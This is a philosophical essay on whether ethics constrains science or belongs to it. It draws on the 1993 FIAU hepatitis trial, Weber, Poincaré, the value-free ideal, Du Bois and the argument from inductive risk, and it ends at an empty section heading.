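# Is Ethics a Limit on Science or Part of Doing It?

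## What does it mean to say that ethics limits science or belongs to it?

The ethics of science concerns what scientists owe to the people and animals they study, to one another, and to everyone affected by their results. Almost everyone agrees that scientists have such duties, but people disagree about whether those duties are part of science itself. On one view, science is the pursuit of knowledge, and ethics limits it from outside by ruling out certain questions, methods and uses. On the other, moral judgement is part of scientific work, and science without it is worse as science. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because "science" and "ethics" each have several meanings.

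### A drug trial in four stages

In March 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began giving an experimental drug called fialuridine (FIAU) to fifteen people with hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. Late in June one of them went into hospital with a failing liver. The doctors told everyone to stop taking the drug, but six more patients became severely ill over the following weeks. Five of the fifteen died, and liver transplants probably saved two others. The US health secretary commissioned an outside inquiry, published as the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

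Values can enter research at four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and spreading and applying the result. The list appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* and goes back to a 1917 essay by the German sociologist Max Weber.

Compassion had at least as much to do with the choice to work on hepatitis B as curiosity did. Chronic infection can scar the liver until a transplant is the only remedy. The only approved drug, interferon, suppressed the virus in just a third of patients, had to be injected and had toxic effects.

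The evidence then had to come from sick people. Animal tests provided only some of it, and the previous FIAU trial had stopped at 28 days because there was not enough animal data on longer courses. Its consent form warned of seizures and nerve pain. The Institute of Medicine committee held that doctors who run a trial must look after their patients even when this conflicts with collecting the data. In the 1993 trial, when side effects worsened after the ninth week, the doctors cut the dose for four patients and eventually stopped it for three. Such changes protect patients but make it harder to tell what a fixed dose does.

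The evidence that FIAU was harming patients was hard to interpret. Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so doctors generally take a rise in those enzymes as a sign of harm. But in hepatitis B, the enzymes also tend to flare when a patient is clearing the virus. Investigators in an earlier FIAU trial saw the enzymes rise while the virus fell dramatically, and they concluded that the treatment was working. After the deaths, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) task force reviewed the earlier trials and counted any rise to more than three times a patient's baseline, at any point in six months, as a drug-related event. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the task force found enzyme changes or symptoms that suggested harm in 29.1% of the patients in three earlier trials. The Institute of Medicine committee objected to the definition because it assumed that the drug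 had caused everything that went wrong.

Part of that is an ordinary dispute about evidence. Part of it, arguably, is a dispute about which mistake would be worse. A rule that counts every bad event suits someone who most fears missing a poison, and a rule that waits for proof of cause suits someone who most fears losing a good drug. (In the fatal trial the enzymes turned out to be a poor guide anyway. Livers failed with hardly any rise.)

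The drug company Eli Lilly halted another FIAU trial as soon as it learned of the result. The inquiry had to consider whether to change the rules for trials and what burdens new rules would place on later ones. Stricter rules protect volunteers but may delay drugs that other patients are waiting for.

Hardly anyone objects to moral values guiding the choice of a problem or the use of a result. Philosophers disagree about the two stages in between, gathering evidence and interpreting it. Weber drew the line in much the same place. In his essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, social scientists pick problems because of what people value, but must then solve them "non-evaluatively". Even in the middle stages, nobody serious denies that consent matters morally. People disagree about whether moral values may affect how scientists interpret the evidence, for instance whether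 a given enzyme rise counts as a cure or as a poisoning.

### What the two words cover

The sociologist Robert Merton noted in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that people use the word "science" for the methods that certify knowledge, the stock of knowledge those methods produce, the values and customs of scientists, or any mixture of these. Four senses matter for the present question. Science can be a body of results, such as the finding that the drug FIAU damages the liver. It can be a method, meaning the procedures by which people test a claim. It can also be a social practice, meaning the things scientists do together when they train students, treat volunteers, argue and publish. Hicks and Stapleford, in *The Virtues of Scientific Practice*, build a theory of such "communal practices" on the moral philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre. Science can also be an institution with posts,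 budgets and rewards, whose goal, according to Merton, is to extend certified knowledge.

"Ethics" also has several meanings. It can mean moral principles that bind everyone. It can mean the norms of a profession, which for scientists include publishing their findings and not fabricating them. Or it can mean rules enforced through the law or by an ethics committee, which must approve a study before it starts (Americans call this an institutional review board). These meanings overlap. Resnik, in *Philosophical Foundations of Scientific Ethics*, grounds the professional norms partly in science's own goals and partly in the norms of the wider society. The meanings can also conflict, because ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Ethics in the Science Classroom*, draws strength from law and established practice but also criticises both.

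During fieldwork among scientists who study animal behaviour, the anthropologist Matei Candea encountered a conflict between ethics regulations and a researcher's moral concern for her animals. In Candea, *The anthropology of science as an anthropology of ethics (and vice versa)*, a doctoral researcher complains about the official rules on caging birds and moving them between shared and single cages. She objected on both scientific and moral grounds, because she thought the people who wrote the rules knew too little about how different species live together, and that following the rules exactly would distress the birds in her care.

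Whether ethics limits science or belongs to it depends on what "science" and "ethics" mean. If science means its results and ethics means moral principles, ethics will seem foreign to science. The statement that FIAU damages the liver can be true or false but not cruel, and it would be just as true if someone had learned it through a cruel experiment, such as deliberately poisoning prisoners. If science means its daily practice and ethics means the profession's norms, ethics will seem to be everywhere in science, because a laboratory runs on trust and fair credit. If science means its method and ethics means enforced rules, ethics will probably seem like a form to fill in before the real work begins.

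In *The Multiple Aspects of the Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Evandro Agazzi (2021) treats science as both a system of knowledge and a system of activities. He argues that only cognitive values, such as empirical adequacy and logical rigour, may decide whether a scientific statement is valid, but that moral, social and political judgement is legitimate when considering how scientists work, why they do it and what comes of it. He admits that respecting the autonomy of scientific knowledge while also serving these other values is delicate.

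Agazzi's distinction settles many disputes. It lets a person condemn an experiment and still believe its data, or admire the conduct of a trial whose conclusion is wrong. It works less well for the decision to accept a claim. When the FIAU doctors concluded that the drug was safe enough for a six-month trial, they were judging whether a claim was valid and also taking an action that affected fifteen people, so their conclusion belongs to both of Agazzi's systems.

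Philosophers distinguish epistemic from non-epistemic values. Epistemic values are qualities prized because they serve knowledge, such as accuracy, explanatory power and consistency with what is already known. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or personal, such as public health, fairness and the protection of nature. Epistemic values call for judgement too. A researcher fitting a curve to data often has to choose between a simple curve and a complicated one that runs closer to the points, and no formula settles how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Most philosophers regard that kind of judgement as harmless because they take epistemic values to be signs of truth. Non-epistemic values cause more concern, and the norm that they should stay out of the assessment of evidence is called the value-free ideal. Honesty is hard to classify. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good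 for Science*, counts it with truth and accuracy among the values that nobody contests in science, but it is also plainly a moral virtue.

### The constraint view and the integration view

The constraint view holds that ethics limits science from outside. It starts from the fact that some methods that would yield useful data are off limits. The Prindle Institute's *Ethics of Science* makes this point in its account of research ethics, the moral rules on how research treats those it affects. If a forbidden experiment would have taught us something, then the ban is separate from the knowledge and prevents us from gaining it. The view also keeps moral opinions from settling factual questions, since they can't change how toxic a drug is. Someone who holds that ethics plays no part in scientific reasoning can still want very strict limits on research.

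In *Science and Ethics* (2003), the Iranian philosopher Reza Davari Ardakani answers the objection that scientists must at least be honest and that honesty is ethical. He compares a scientist who follows the rules of method to a driver who follows the rules of the road. We respect such a driver, but keeping to the rules is mostly habit, and a moral act requires someone to recognise a commitment and decide on it. This argument is better than it may look, but it leaves out the scientist who could fake a career-making result and chooses not to, which is surely a decision. Davari Ardakani does not want to free science from morals, and he ends by agreeing with writers who thought that science turns to savagery when people separate it from ethical ends.

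Candea gives a history of the constraint view, drawing on the historian Steven Shapin. Shapin found that into the early twentieth century, people commonly expected a life in science to require or produce unusual moral qualities. By the mid to late century, they had come to think of scientists as morally no different from anyone else. Candea sees a clear correlation between this change and the suspicion that outsiders should regulate what scientists do.

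Defenders of the integration view, on which moral judgement is part of scientific work, think the constraint view rests on too narrow a picture of science. Briggle and Mitcham (2012), in *Ethics and Science*, grant that if science were neutral about values, ethics could have only an external relation to it. But they point out that people who call science neutral also praise it for freeing us from superstition and speaking truth to power, and they ask how it can be both neutral and good. They suggest that it may be good in one sense because it is neutral in another, a concession that defenders of the constraint view can use. *The makings of good science* goes further, arguing that good science resembles a good life or a good society in that it weighs knowledge against human rights and social justice instead of just accumulating as much knowledge as possible.

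The integration view contains three claims. A person can hold any one of them without the others, and these writers do not all defend the same ones.

One claim is that moral judgement enters into how scientists assess evidence and accept hypotheses, as it may have done when two expert bodies counted the same enzyme rises differently. Another is that knowledge depends on norms of honesty, so there is less of it where scientists abandon them. Merton thought scientists' norms had a methodological purpose but were also binding because scientists believed them "right and good". The last claim is that ethical deliberation should happen during research as well as before it.

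Merton's norm of universalism shows how someone can accept the honesty claim without the other two. He thought scientists were morally bound to test every claim against impersonal criteria settled beforehand, and to give no weight to the race, nationality or class of the person making it. A hospital that puts an ethicist on a research team to watch over the patients but forbids her to touch the statistics accepts the claim about timing and rejects the one about reasoning. Conversely, someone who believes that tolerance for error is a moral choice might want a regulator to make that choice once, in public, before anybody sees the data.

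FIAU offers only limited support for the claim about timing, because it is a single case. The hardest questions arose during and between trials, so no committee could have answered them when it approved a plan. One patient in the 28-day trial died four months after his last dose, with a strange set of symptoms. Before starting the next trial, the investigators discussed the death with the drug's sponsor, their ethics committee, pathologists and the FDA. The Institute of Medicine committee thought these discussions explained why the investigators stopped so quickly when the same syndrome appeared in June 1993, though five people still died.

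The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen instead divides the ethics of science by where its moral demands come from. *What Is 'Good Science'?* (Tollefsen 2020) separates an external, a social and an internal ethics. The external ethics covers limits that hold whatever a scientist hopes to learn, such as the US federal rules that protect human subjects. The social ethics covers science's dealings with the society that funds it and lives with its effects. The internal ethics consists of the virtues that inquiry calls for. A review of his earlier book *Biomedical Research and Beyond* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists these virtues as justice, courage, temperateness, prudence, honesty, studiousness and integrity. In Tollefsen's view, only the external ethics gives any reason to think that good science might be morally bad.

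Weapons research makes that last point doubtful. According to *Values in Science*, a weapons project can follow all of Merton's norms, pass every scientific test and still raise moral questions about its purpose. Such a project seems to be good science with a bad social purpose. If so, the social ethics of science can also diverge from scientific quality. Tollefsen could answer that science which serves a bad end is not good science in the full sense. But that removes the disagreement only by broadening the meaning of "good", which a defender of the constraint view has no reason to accept.

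She can accept the claim about timing, since limits apply throughout a study and someone may as well check them the whole time. She can also accept most of the claim about honesty if she follows Davari Ardakani and treats honesty as a rule of method. But she has to reject the claim about reasoning outright, because it brings moral judgement into deciding whether to accept a hypothesis, and she thinks only the evidence should count there.

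## What is the case for keeping moral values out of scientific reasoning?

One reason to think that only evidence should settle a scientific question is logical. A moral rule can't show that a drug works, and even if the drug does work, it doesn't follow that anybody ought to take it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré argues for the second point in "La morale et la science", a 1910 lecture included in his posthumous collection *Dernières pensées* (1917).

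### Poincaré and Weber

Poincaré was joining a quarrel that Príncipe (2024), in *Henri Poincaré*, traces back to 1895. That year the critic Ferdinand Brunetière wrote of the bankruptcy of science because it could not give people a foundation for ethics, and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot replied that only science had the moral force to found a society of equals. Poincaré thought it was equally mistaken to hope for a scientific morality and to fear that science would destroy morality, for a reason he called "purely grammatical". The principles of science, the postulates of geometry and the results of experiments are all in the indicative mood, and if both premises of an argument are in the indicative, so is its conclusion. No combination of scientific statements can therefore lead to "do this" or "don't do that", so science can neither prove nor refute a moral rule.

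Science can still supply one premise of a moral argument. Poincaré's pattern runs: do this; nobody can do this without doing that; so do that. A doctor might reason that she must help her hepatitis patients, that she can't help them without suppressing the virus, and that she must therefore suppress it. The first premise is an imperative, which Poincaré thought came from feeling, such as pity or love of one's country. He compared a morality built on proof alone to a machine with many moving parts and nothing to drive them. In a 1903 speech to Paris students, he had said that ethics shows us what to aim for and science, given the aim, shows us the means. He said the two have their own domains, "which touch but do not penetrate", and can't contradict each other because they never meet.

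Poincaré's grammatical argument shows that science alone can't overturn a moral rule, but it doesn't show that moral rules have no bearing on science. Running an experiment and publishing a result are actions, and imperatives apply to actions. Poincaré recognized this when he discussed experiments on live animals. He described a conflict of duties, in which a biologist should do only experiments that are really useful and should keep the pain to a minimum. But he wanted to leave this to the biologist's conscience. He thought a law would be "a little ridiculous", because no authority can lay down rules for deciding whether an experiment is useful.

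Accepting a hypothesis can be an action too, as it was when the FIAU doctors judged their drug safe enough for a longer trial. "Patients ought to recover" is no evidence that a drug cures them, and treating it as evidence is wishful thinking. But a duty to protect patients might affect how much evidence a doctor should demand before calling the drug safe, and the grammar of syllogisms doesn't rule that out. Poincaré held a stricter view of scientific thinking. In a 1909 lecture in Brussels, he said that thought must never submit to a dogma, a party, a passion or an interest, or to anything except the facts. This rule about how to reason needs a separate defence.

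In his 1917 essay, Max Weber similarly asked scholars and teachers to keep establishing facts separate from making their own practical evaluations. They could still have convictions, and they could study morals, since the values people hold are themselves facts. He even thought an anarchist might make a good scholar of law, because someone who rejects the law's basic assumptions may notice problems in what everyone else takes for granted. According to Weber, a scholar can tell people which means will serve their ends, what they will have to give up by using those means, and whether their ends conflict, but the choice is theirs. He particularly disliked professors who used the authority of their science to preach from the lectern to students who could not answer back.

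### What the value-free ideal rules out

Philosophers have since turned this demand into the value-free ideal. Its usual wording comes from one of its critics, Heather Douglas, whom Kevin Elliott quotes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025). It asks that the judgements by which scientists evaluate and accept results be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". It does not restrict epistemic values. Because the ideal concerns how scientists ought to reason, examples of scientists who fell short of it do not refute it.

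The value-free ideal is much narrower than its name suggests. A doctor in the FIAU trial can choose her topic out of pity, refuse to enrol anyone who has not given informed consent, and campaign afterwards to keep the drug off the market, all without violating the ideal. She violates it only if her pity, or her loyalty to the drug's sponsor, influences her judgment of whether a rise in liver enzymes is a sign of harm. The ideal is therefore the philosophical form of the constraint view, and like that view it is compatible with very strict moral limits on research.

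The philosopher Hugh Lacey, in the *Conclusion* to his book *Is Science Value Free?*, divides the idea of value-free science into three parts, which he calls impartiality, neutrality and autonomy:

- Impartiality means that scientists accept a theory if, and only if, it shows the cognitive values (roughly, the epistemic ones) to a high degree, given the relevant data and the most rigorous standards available.
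- Neutrality means that people with any viable set of values can find accepted theories that they could apply to further those values significantly.
- Autonomy means that scientific communities and their institutions work towards impartiality and neutrality without interference from outside.

A defender of the constraint view needs only impartiality, not neutrality or autonomy. Suppose that medical researchers studied only drugs that a company could patent, and judged every one of them with perfect rigour. Their work would be impartial but not neutral, because someone who cared most about cheap prevention would find little in it to use. An ethics committee that can forbid a study limits scientists' autonomy on any ordinary reading, yet people who want ethics to limit science usually approve of such committees. Poincaré's position on animal experiments was closer to a defence of autonomy,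 since he accepted the limit but wanted scientists to enforce it themselves. *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities* (Lacey, 2018) also separates these ideals. It answers objections to Lacey's account, which criticises the claim that science is value free but defends impartiality as an ideal.

### Truth, democracy and trust

Philosophers have given three main reasons why people with different moral views should agree to leave those views out when they assess evidence.

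The first argument is that values make science less reliable. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, mention two examples. Soviet genetics was ruined under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendel's theory of inheritance partly because it conflicted with Soviet principles. In the study of apes and monkeys, which men dominated until the 1970s, researchers' assumptions about the sexes affected what they saw and led them to false theories about how females reproduce and compete for rank. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, bias and replicability* that anyone who allows non-epistemic values into the justification of hypotheses must also legitimise biased choices of method and other questionable practices. Such practices contribute to the replication crisis, in which many published findings were not reproduced when other researchers repeated the work.

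Some critics of the ideal reply by distinguishing values from biases, as Elliott and Douglas do in answering a similar charge from the philosopher Robert Hudson. The belief that public health matters more than short-term profit is a value, which someone can defend openly, but a scientist is biased if social pressure pushes them towards a result. The distinction is sound, though I doubt it is always easy to apply to oneself. Other critics go further and argue that a community of scientists with varied motives may find the truth more often than a community of pure truth-seekers, because its members will notice different mistakes. If they are right, the reliability argument shows only that a single unexamined set of values is dangerous, as it was in the study of apes.

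The second argument appeals to democracy. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that because scientific findings inform political decisions, experts who built their own values into the findings would be setting collective goals that elected institutions should set. Hicks (2023) presents the philosopher Greg Lusk's version of the argument. The first premise is that no set of non-epistemic values should have undue influence on coercive political decisions in a democracy. The second is that such values have undue influence if they play a role in the empirical justification of those decisions. The conclusion is that they should play no such role. Lusk disputes the second premise.

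The weak premise seems to be that moral values always have undue influence when they affect what scientists report. Suppose a parliament openly instructs its toxicologists to treat a chemical as dangerous on fairly slight evidence. A moral value then affects what they report, but voters' representatives chose it and can change it, so its influence is hard to call undue. The democratic argument therefore seems to count against scientists' private values, but not against values as such. Some philosophers have drawn this conclusion. De Melo-Martín and Intemann, for example, think scientists can still honour the value-free ideal if they decide how much evidence is enough by the values of the people affected instead of their own.

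This reply doesn't address Betz's other argument. Citing Weber, he points out that people also rely on science in their private decisions, and that moral assumptions hidden in the findings would threaten their autonomy. A man whose liver is failing may accept a risk that a regulator would refuse on behalf of a healthy population. If "safe" on his prescription already includes the regulator's tolerance for risk, he can't substitute his own, even if the regulator's was chosen democratically. He needs to know how likely the harm is, and Betz believes scientists can tell him by stating their uncertainty openly instead of giving unqualified conclusions.

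The American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois gave a different democratic argument, which Bright (2017) reconstructs in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* from writings spread over half a century. Du Bois distinguished the immediate aim of science from its mediate aim. The mediate aim, and the reason a society pays for science, was social reform, which in his case meant improving the condition of Black Americans. The immediate aim was to discover the truth, and he held that this alone should motivate scientists in their work. He thought that people who tried to pursue both aims at once would achieve neither.

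According to Bright, Du Bois thought democracies decide well because they pool what many people know. He argued that women should have the vote because no man can know women's wants as well as women do. A scientist who holds back a finding because she thinks it dangerous, or who favours the hypothesis she thinks will do most good, substitutes her own judgment for everyone else's. Du Bois accused white American historians of doing this on a large scale when they wrote about the years after the Civil War. He thought they had compromised the truth about the past to keep the peace. He also criticised Black historians whose work he sympathised with for wanting to prove a case.

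Du Bois also gave the third answer, that the public will not trust scientists who have other motives. In 1898 he expected people in the South, Black and white, to suspect that any study of race hid a scheme for racial mixing, political advantage or deportation to Africa. They might refuse to allow the research or to act on its results. So scientists had to seek only the truth and be known to do so. He thought pretending would not work, because people would find out and stop trusting them.

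Bright thinks nobody in this debate has properly justified the claim about what the public trusts, and Menon and Stegenga note that it is an empirical matter that may vary between societies. Du Bois also had second thoughts. Looking back on his career, he compared himself to a man forced to build a bridge across a stream without waiting for anyone to test the materials, because the problems he studied required action before the evidence was in. Bright reads this as an admission that the stakes can sometimes justify accepting a hypothesis on less evidence than usual, which the younger Du Bois had forbidden.

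### Aiming at something nobody can reach

Most philosophers who work on the question have given up the ideal. Elliott, himself a critic, calls rejection of its usual form the "dominant position among philosophers of science". He is describing the literature, not reporting a survey, but defenders of the ideal such as Menon and Stegenga also write of an emerging consensus that value freedom is unattainable. The best-known reason concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

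Menon and Stegenga grant, for the sake of argument, that science can't be value free and that it might be bad if it were. They argue that scientists should aim for value freedom anyway.

Menon and Stegenga first define what counts as the influence of a value. For example, two doctors might look at the same blood tests. One, who most fears missing a poison, concludes that the drug is damaging the liver. The other, who most fears losing a good drug, denies that the tests show this. An inference has what Menon and Stegenga call a bifurcation point if swapping one doctor's values for the other's would lead to an incompatible conclusion from the same evidence. It isn't enough for the conclusions to differ. An economist who measures absolute poverty and one who measures poverty relative to average income will produce different figures, but they contradict each other only if both claim to be measuring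 the same thing. The values must also be ones that people actually hold, since otherwise every inference would contain infinitely many bifurcation points.

On this account, scientists move closer to value freedom by removing bifurcation points. They can already do this by assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping doctors from knowing who got which. They can also collect more evidence until it either satisfies both the cautious doctor and the hopeful one or shows both that the hypothesis has failed. Or they can report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to somebody else.

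These methods have drawbacks. More evidence takes money and time, a randomised trial may be wrong if it withholds a treatment that people need, and a report can become so guarded that nobody can act on it. At some point, going further isn't worthwhile. Deciding where to stop is itself a moral judgement, which might seem to undermine the case for keeping moral values out of scientific reasoning. Menon and Stegenga reply that this judgement sets limits on the inquiry and is not a step in the inference. People can argue about how much evidence to collect, or how precise a report has to be, before anybody has seen the data. By contrast, a disagreement about whether the data in hand are enough to call a drug toxic is a bifurcation point. Their reply fits the constraint view well, since it lets ethics limit how far scientists may go while they try to base their conclusions on the evidence.

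Even when scientists have done everything they practically can to remove values from their reasoning, some values will still affect their conclusions. Menon and Stegenga call these the minimal value set, and they think a scientific community should really want to reach this state. They argue that the way to reach it is to try to remove all values, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will prove impossible to remove, but everyone knows roughly what removing them all would mean. They compare this to looking for treasure buried in a desert where every patch looks the same. You know that the treasure is at the nearest point you can reach to a giant red rock. You don't want to get to the rock itself, which is a cliff full of snakes, and a crevasse would stop you anyway, but you can find the treasure by walking towards the rock until you can go no further.

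Scientists can also get better at limiting the influence of values as their methods improve. Before Ronald Fisher introduced randomisation into the design of experiments, it was hard to conceive of the bias that it prevents. More recently, critics worried that drug companies' profit motive was affecting which trials were published, and medical researchers began to require that trials be registered in advance. Menon and Stegenga take such cases to show that people who try to eliminate the influence of values will invent methods that people who merely keep it low would not. I find this the least convincing step in their argument, because someone who only wanted less influence would also have reason to welcome a better method. I find their claim that no one can know in advance how far this influence can be reduced more convincing.

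The argument also works better for a whole discipline over decades than for a doctor who has to decide this week whether to continue a trial. Menon and Stegenga can suggest that she write a conditional report, which states what follows if one fears one kind of error more and what follows if one fears the other. That is honest, but somebody must still choose. Their defence also means that a defender of the constraint view can no longer maintain that ethics plays no part in scientific reasoning, only that scientists should keep trying to reduce that part.

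In a short essay for a master's course, *What is the value free ideal and should scientists strive to uphold it?*, Karliuk (2025) similarly separates the goal of value-free science from the question of whether scientists achieve it. He points out that everyone lies sometimes, but we don't conclude that people should stop trying to be honest. The men who studied apes wrongly believed that their work was free of values. Karliuk thinks this is a reason for scientists to give up that belief, but not the goal.

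He then recasts the ideal as a limit on when scientists may resort to moral values. He borrows a test of proportionality from legal theory, which asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. Suppose toxicologists can't tell from the evidence alone whether to call a chemical dangerous. A moral judgement might be suitable, because it serves the legitimate aim of settling the question without being arbitrary. It would be necessary only if no milder option would work, so it might fail here if they could simply report the uncertainty to a policymaker. If it passes, they must still check that the moral value does not have an excessive effect on the inquiry compared with the epistemic values.

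Karliuk admits that applying the test takes value judgements. He also allows that moral values might sometimes outweigh even the priority of evidence, where sticking to that priority could do far-reaching harm. This makes his version easier to adopt than the traditional ideal, but it gives up what that ideal existed to protect, because a scientist who follows his test will sometimes let a moral value help decide what she accepts. Many critics of the ideal ask for no more than that.

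## Can a scientist accept a hypothesis without a moral judgement?

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one always risks being wrong. According to the argument from inductive risk, she can't decide how much of that risk to run without judging how bad a mistake would be. C. West Churchman made the argument in 1948, Richard Rudner gave it its standard form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and Carl Hempel gave inductive risk its name in 1965.

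### Drugs and belt buckles

Rudner thought that earlier writers had defended the right conclusion badly. They had pointed out that people must value science to have it at all, that scientists choose their problems, and that scientists have preferences like everyone else. Opponents could answer that all this happens before the science begins or merely gets in its way. Rudner wanted to show that scientists make moral judgements "qua scientist", in the very work that makes them scientists. He reasoned as follows:

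- Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
- No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense.
- So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner took his examples from industrial quality control. If the hypothesis is that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, a mistake could kill people, so we would want to be very sure before accepting it. We would settle for less certainty that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner thought the point was general. He wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the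 problem that way.

Rudner was analysing what accepting a hypothesis requires, and he left the study of how scientists behave to sociologists and psychologists. A scientist who has never consciously weighed how serious a mistake would be is therefore no counterexample, because on his account she has still made that judgement unconsciously.

He gave no formula, but his point has a simple one. It follows from the rule that a rational person chooses the act with the greater expected value, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied to examples like these. Call the hypothesis H and the probability that it is true p. Let A be the cost of accepting H when it is false and R the cost of rejecting H when it is true, and suppose that being right costs nothing. A scientist who accepts H expects to lose (1 − p) × A. If she rejects it, she expects to lose p ×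 R. Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which works out as:

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose passing a poisonous drug would be 99 times as bad as throwing away a good one. Then A is 99 times R, and the bar is 99/100, or 0.99. For the buckles, suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the bar at 0.5. If the evidence makes each hypothesis 0.95 probable, the buckles pass but the drug fails, because accepting the drug carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 99R, or 4.95R, and rejecting it carries an expected loss of only 0.95R.

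The probability she needs before accepting the hypothesis depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. Someone who thinks a poisoning is 999 times as bad as a wasted batch will want a probability of 0.999, and she can't determine by laboratory measurement whether the right ratio is 99 or 999. The evidence bears on p, the probability that the hypothesis is true, while the moral judgement enters through A and R, which represent how bad the two errors are.

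The bar can also fall below one half. Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that emergency rooms try hard not to miss a heart attack and put up with many false alarms as a result. If missing one is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person by mistake, a doctor should accept that a patient is having a heart attack once the probability passes 0.1. Criminal courts set a high bar because they would rather free some guilty people than convict the innocent.

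### Significance and power

Most scientists run a statistical test, typically of a null hypothesis such as "this chemical has no effect", rather than calculate the probability that a hypothesis is true. The significance level is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis if it is true. This error is called a false positive. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. Missing that effect is a false negative.

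Rudner thought scientists make the moral judgement when they choose a significance level. He quoted a statistics textbook's statement that researchers commonly used levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent, none of which had a rigid theoretical justification. A scientist who works at the 5 per cent level will wrongly reject one in twenty of the true null hypotheses she tests. Rudner said, not quite correctly, that she will be wrong one time in twenty, but how often she is wrong overall also depends on the power of her tests and on how many of the hypotheses were true.

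This matters for his own drug example. Suppose that half of all batches are safe, and that a laboratory tests each one at the 5 per cent level with a power of 80 per cent, taking as its null hypothesis that the batch is safe. Of every 100 safe batches, 95 pass the test, and of every 100 poisonous ones, 20 pass. A batch that passes is therefore safe with a probability of 95/115, or about 0.83, which is high enough for buckles but far short of 0.99. To reach 0.99 at the same significance level, the laboratory would need a power of about 99 per cent, so that fewer than one poisonous batch in a hundred passed. In this test the significance level limits how many safe batches the manufacturer loses, while protecting patients depends on the power.

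With a given test, a scientist can reduce false positives only by allowing more false negatives, and vice versa. She can reduce both with a better test or more animals, but this is expensive, so somebody has to decide which errors to spend money preventing. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study on 200 rats.

### Is it only about applied science?

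Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects that Rudner generalised from rare cases such as drugs and atomic bombs, since scientists overwhelmingly assess mundane hypotheses with no apparent human consequences. When Niels Bohr presented his model of the atom in 1913, he could hardly have set his standard of evidence by thinking of nuclear weapons. Norton also thinks that Rudner used the word "scientist" in two senses: a narrow one, in which a scientist reports what the evidence supports, and a broad one, in which she also considers how her work affects society, for instance when she advises on a bomb test. Norton holds that she makes moral judgements only in the broad sense, as a member of society.

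Douglas concedes much of the complaint about rarity. In research on the coherence of atom beams, for example, it is hard to imagine how a mistake could harm anyone outside the field. But she thinks such research is becoming a minority as funders ask for useful results. Where accepting a hypothesis leads to no particular action, Hempel proposed weighing mistakes by the goals of science itself, such as a reliable and systematic body of knowledge. A physicist can then still apply the rule, with A and R standing for confusion and wasted work. This still requires a value judgement, but not an obviously moral one.

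Norton's distinction between the two senses works best for findings that many people work on before anyone uses them. It works less well for a toxicologist whose figures a regulator is waiting to turn into a legal limit. She could say that she accepts the hypothesis as a scientist and publishes it as a member of society, but she was hired to produce that publication.

### Could scientists just report probabilities?

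Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He argued that accepting a hypothesis has consequences only through what people then do. For example, the hypothesis that a vaccine is free from active polio virus doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for monkeys may be too low for children. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people may rely on it in many kinds of decisions, each with different consequences if the law is wrong. Jeffrey therefore thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let users decide whether that is high enough for their purposes. At a probability of 0.95, a vet might use the vaccine and a paediatrician might not. He presented this as the conclusion Rudner's argument leads to,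 not as a fully satisfactory account of science.

Rudner had foreseen the objection and replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, and so has made a value judgement. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. If every degree of confidence required accepting a further hypothesis, nobody could ever finish making up their mind.

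Douglas makes the reply more practical. An estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough to use. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some diseases, such as soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. They don't know the error rate well, and better records are costly or hard to get. If they publish a probability anyway, they are assuming that the unknown errors don't matter much. Stating the probability moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where it is harder for outsiders to see.

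In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele thinks the critics of Rudner's argument were right but that his conclusion still holds for scientists who advise governments. She drops the narrow assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and repairs the reply about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Suppose a ministry asks a toxicologist to rate a chemical's danger as low, moderate or high. She may privately be undecided between moderate and high, but she must choose one publicly, and a factory may close because of it. A numerical scale would reduce this problem without removing it, because her belief is unlikely to be as precise as any number she writes down.

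Jeffrey is therefore right about belief, and largely right about research whose users can handle a probability. His proposal is less helpful to an adviser who must fit an imprecise belief into categories that someone else has set.

### Could the profession decide for them?

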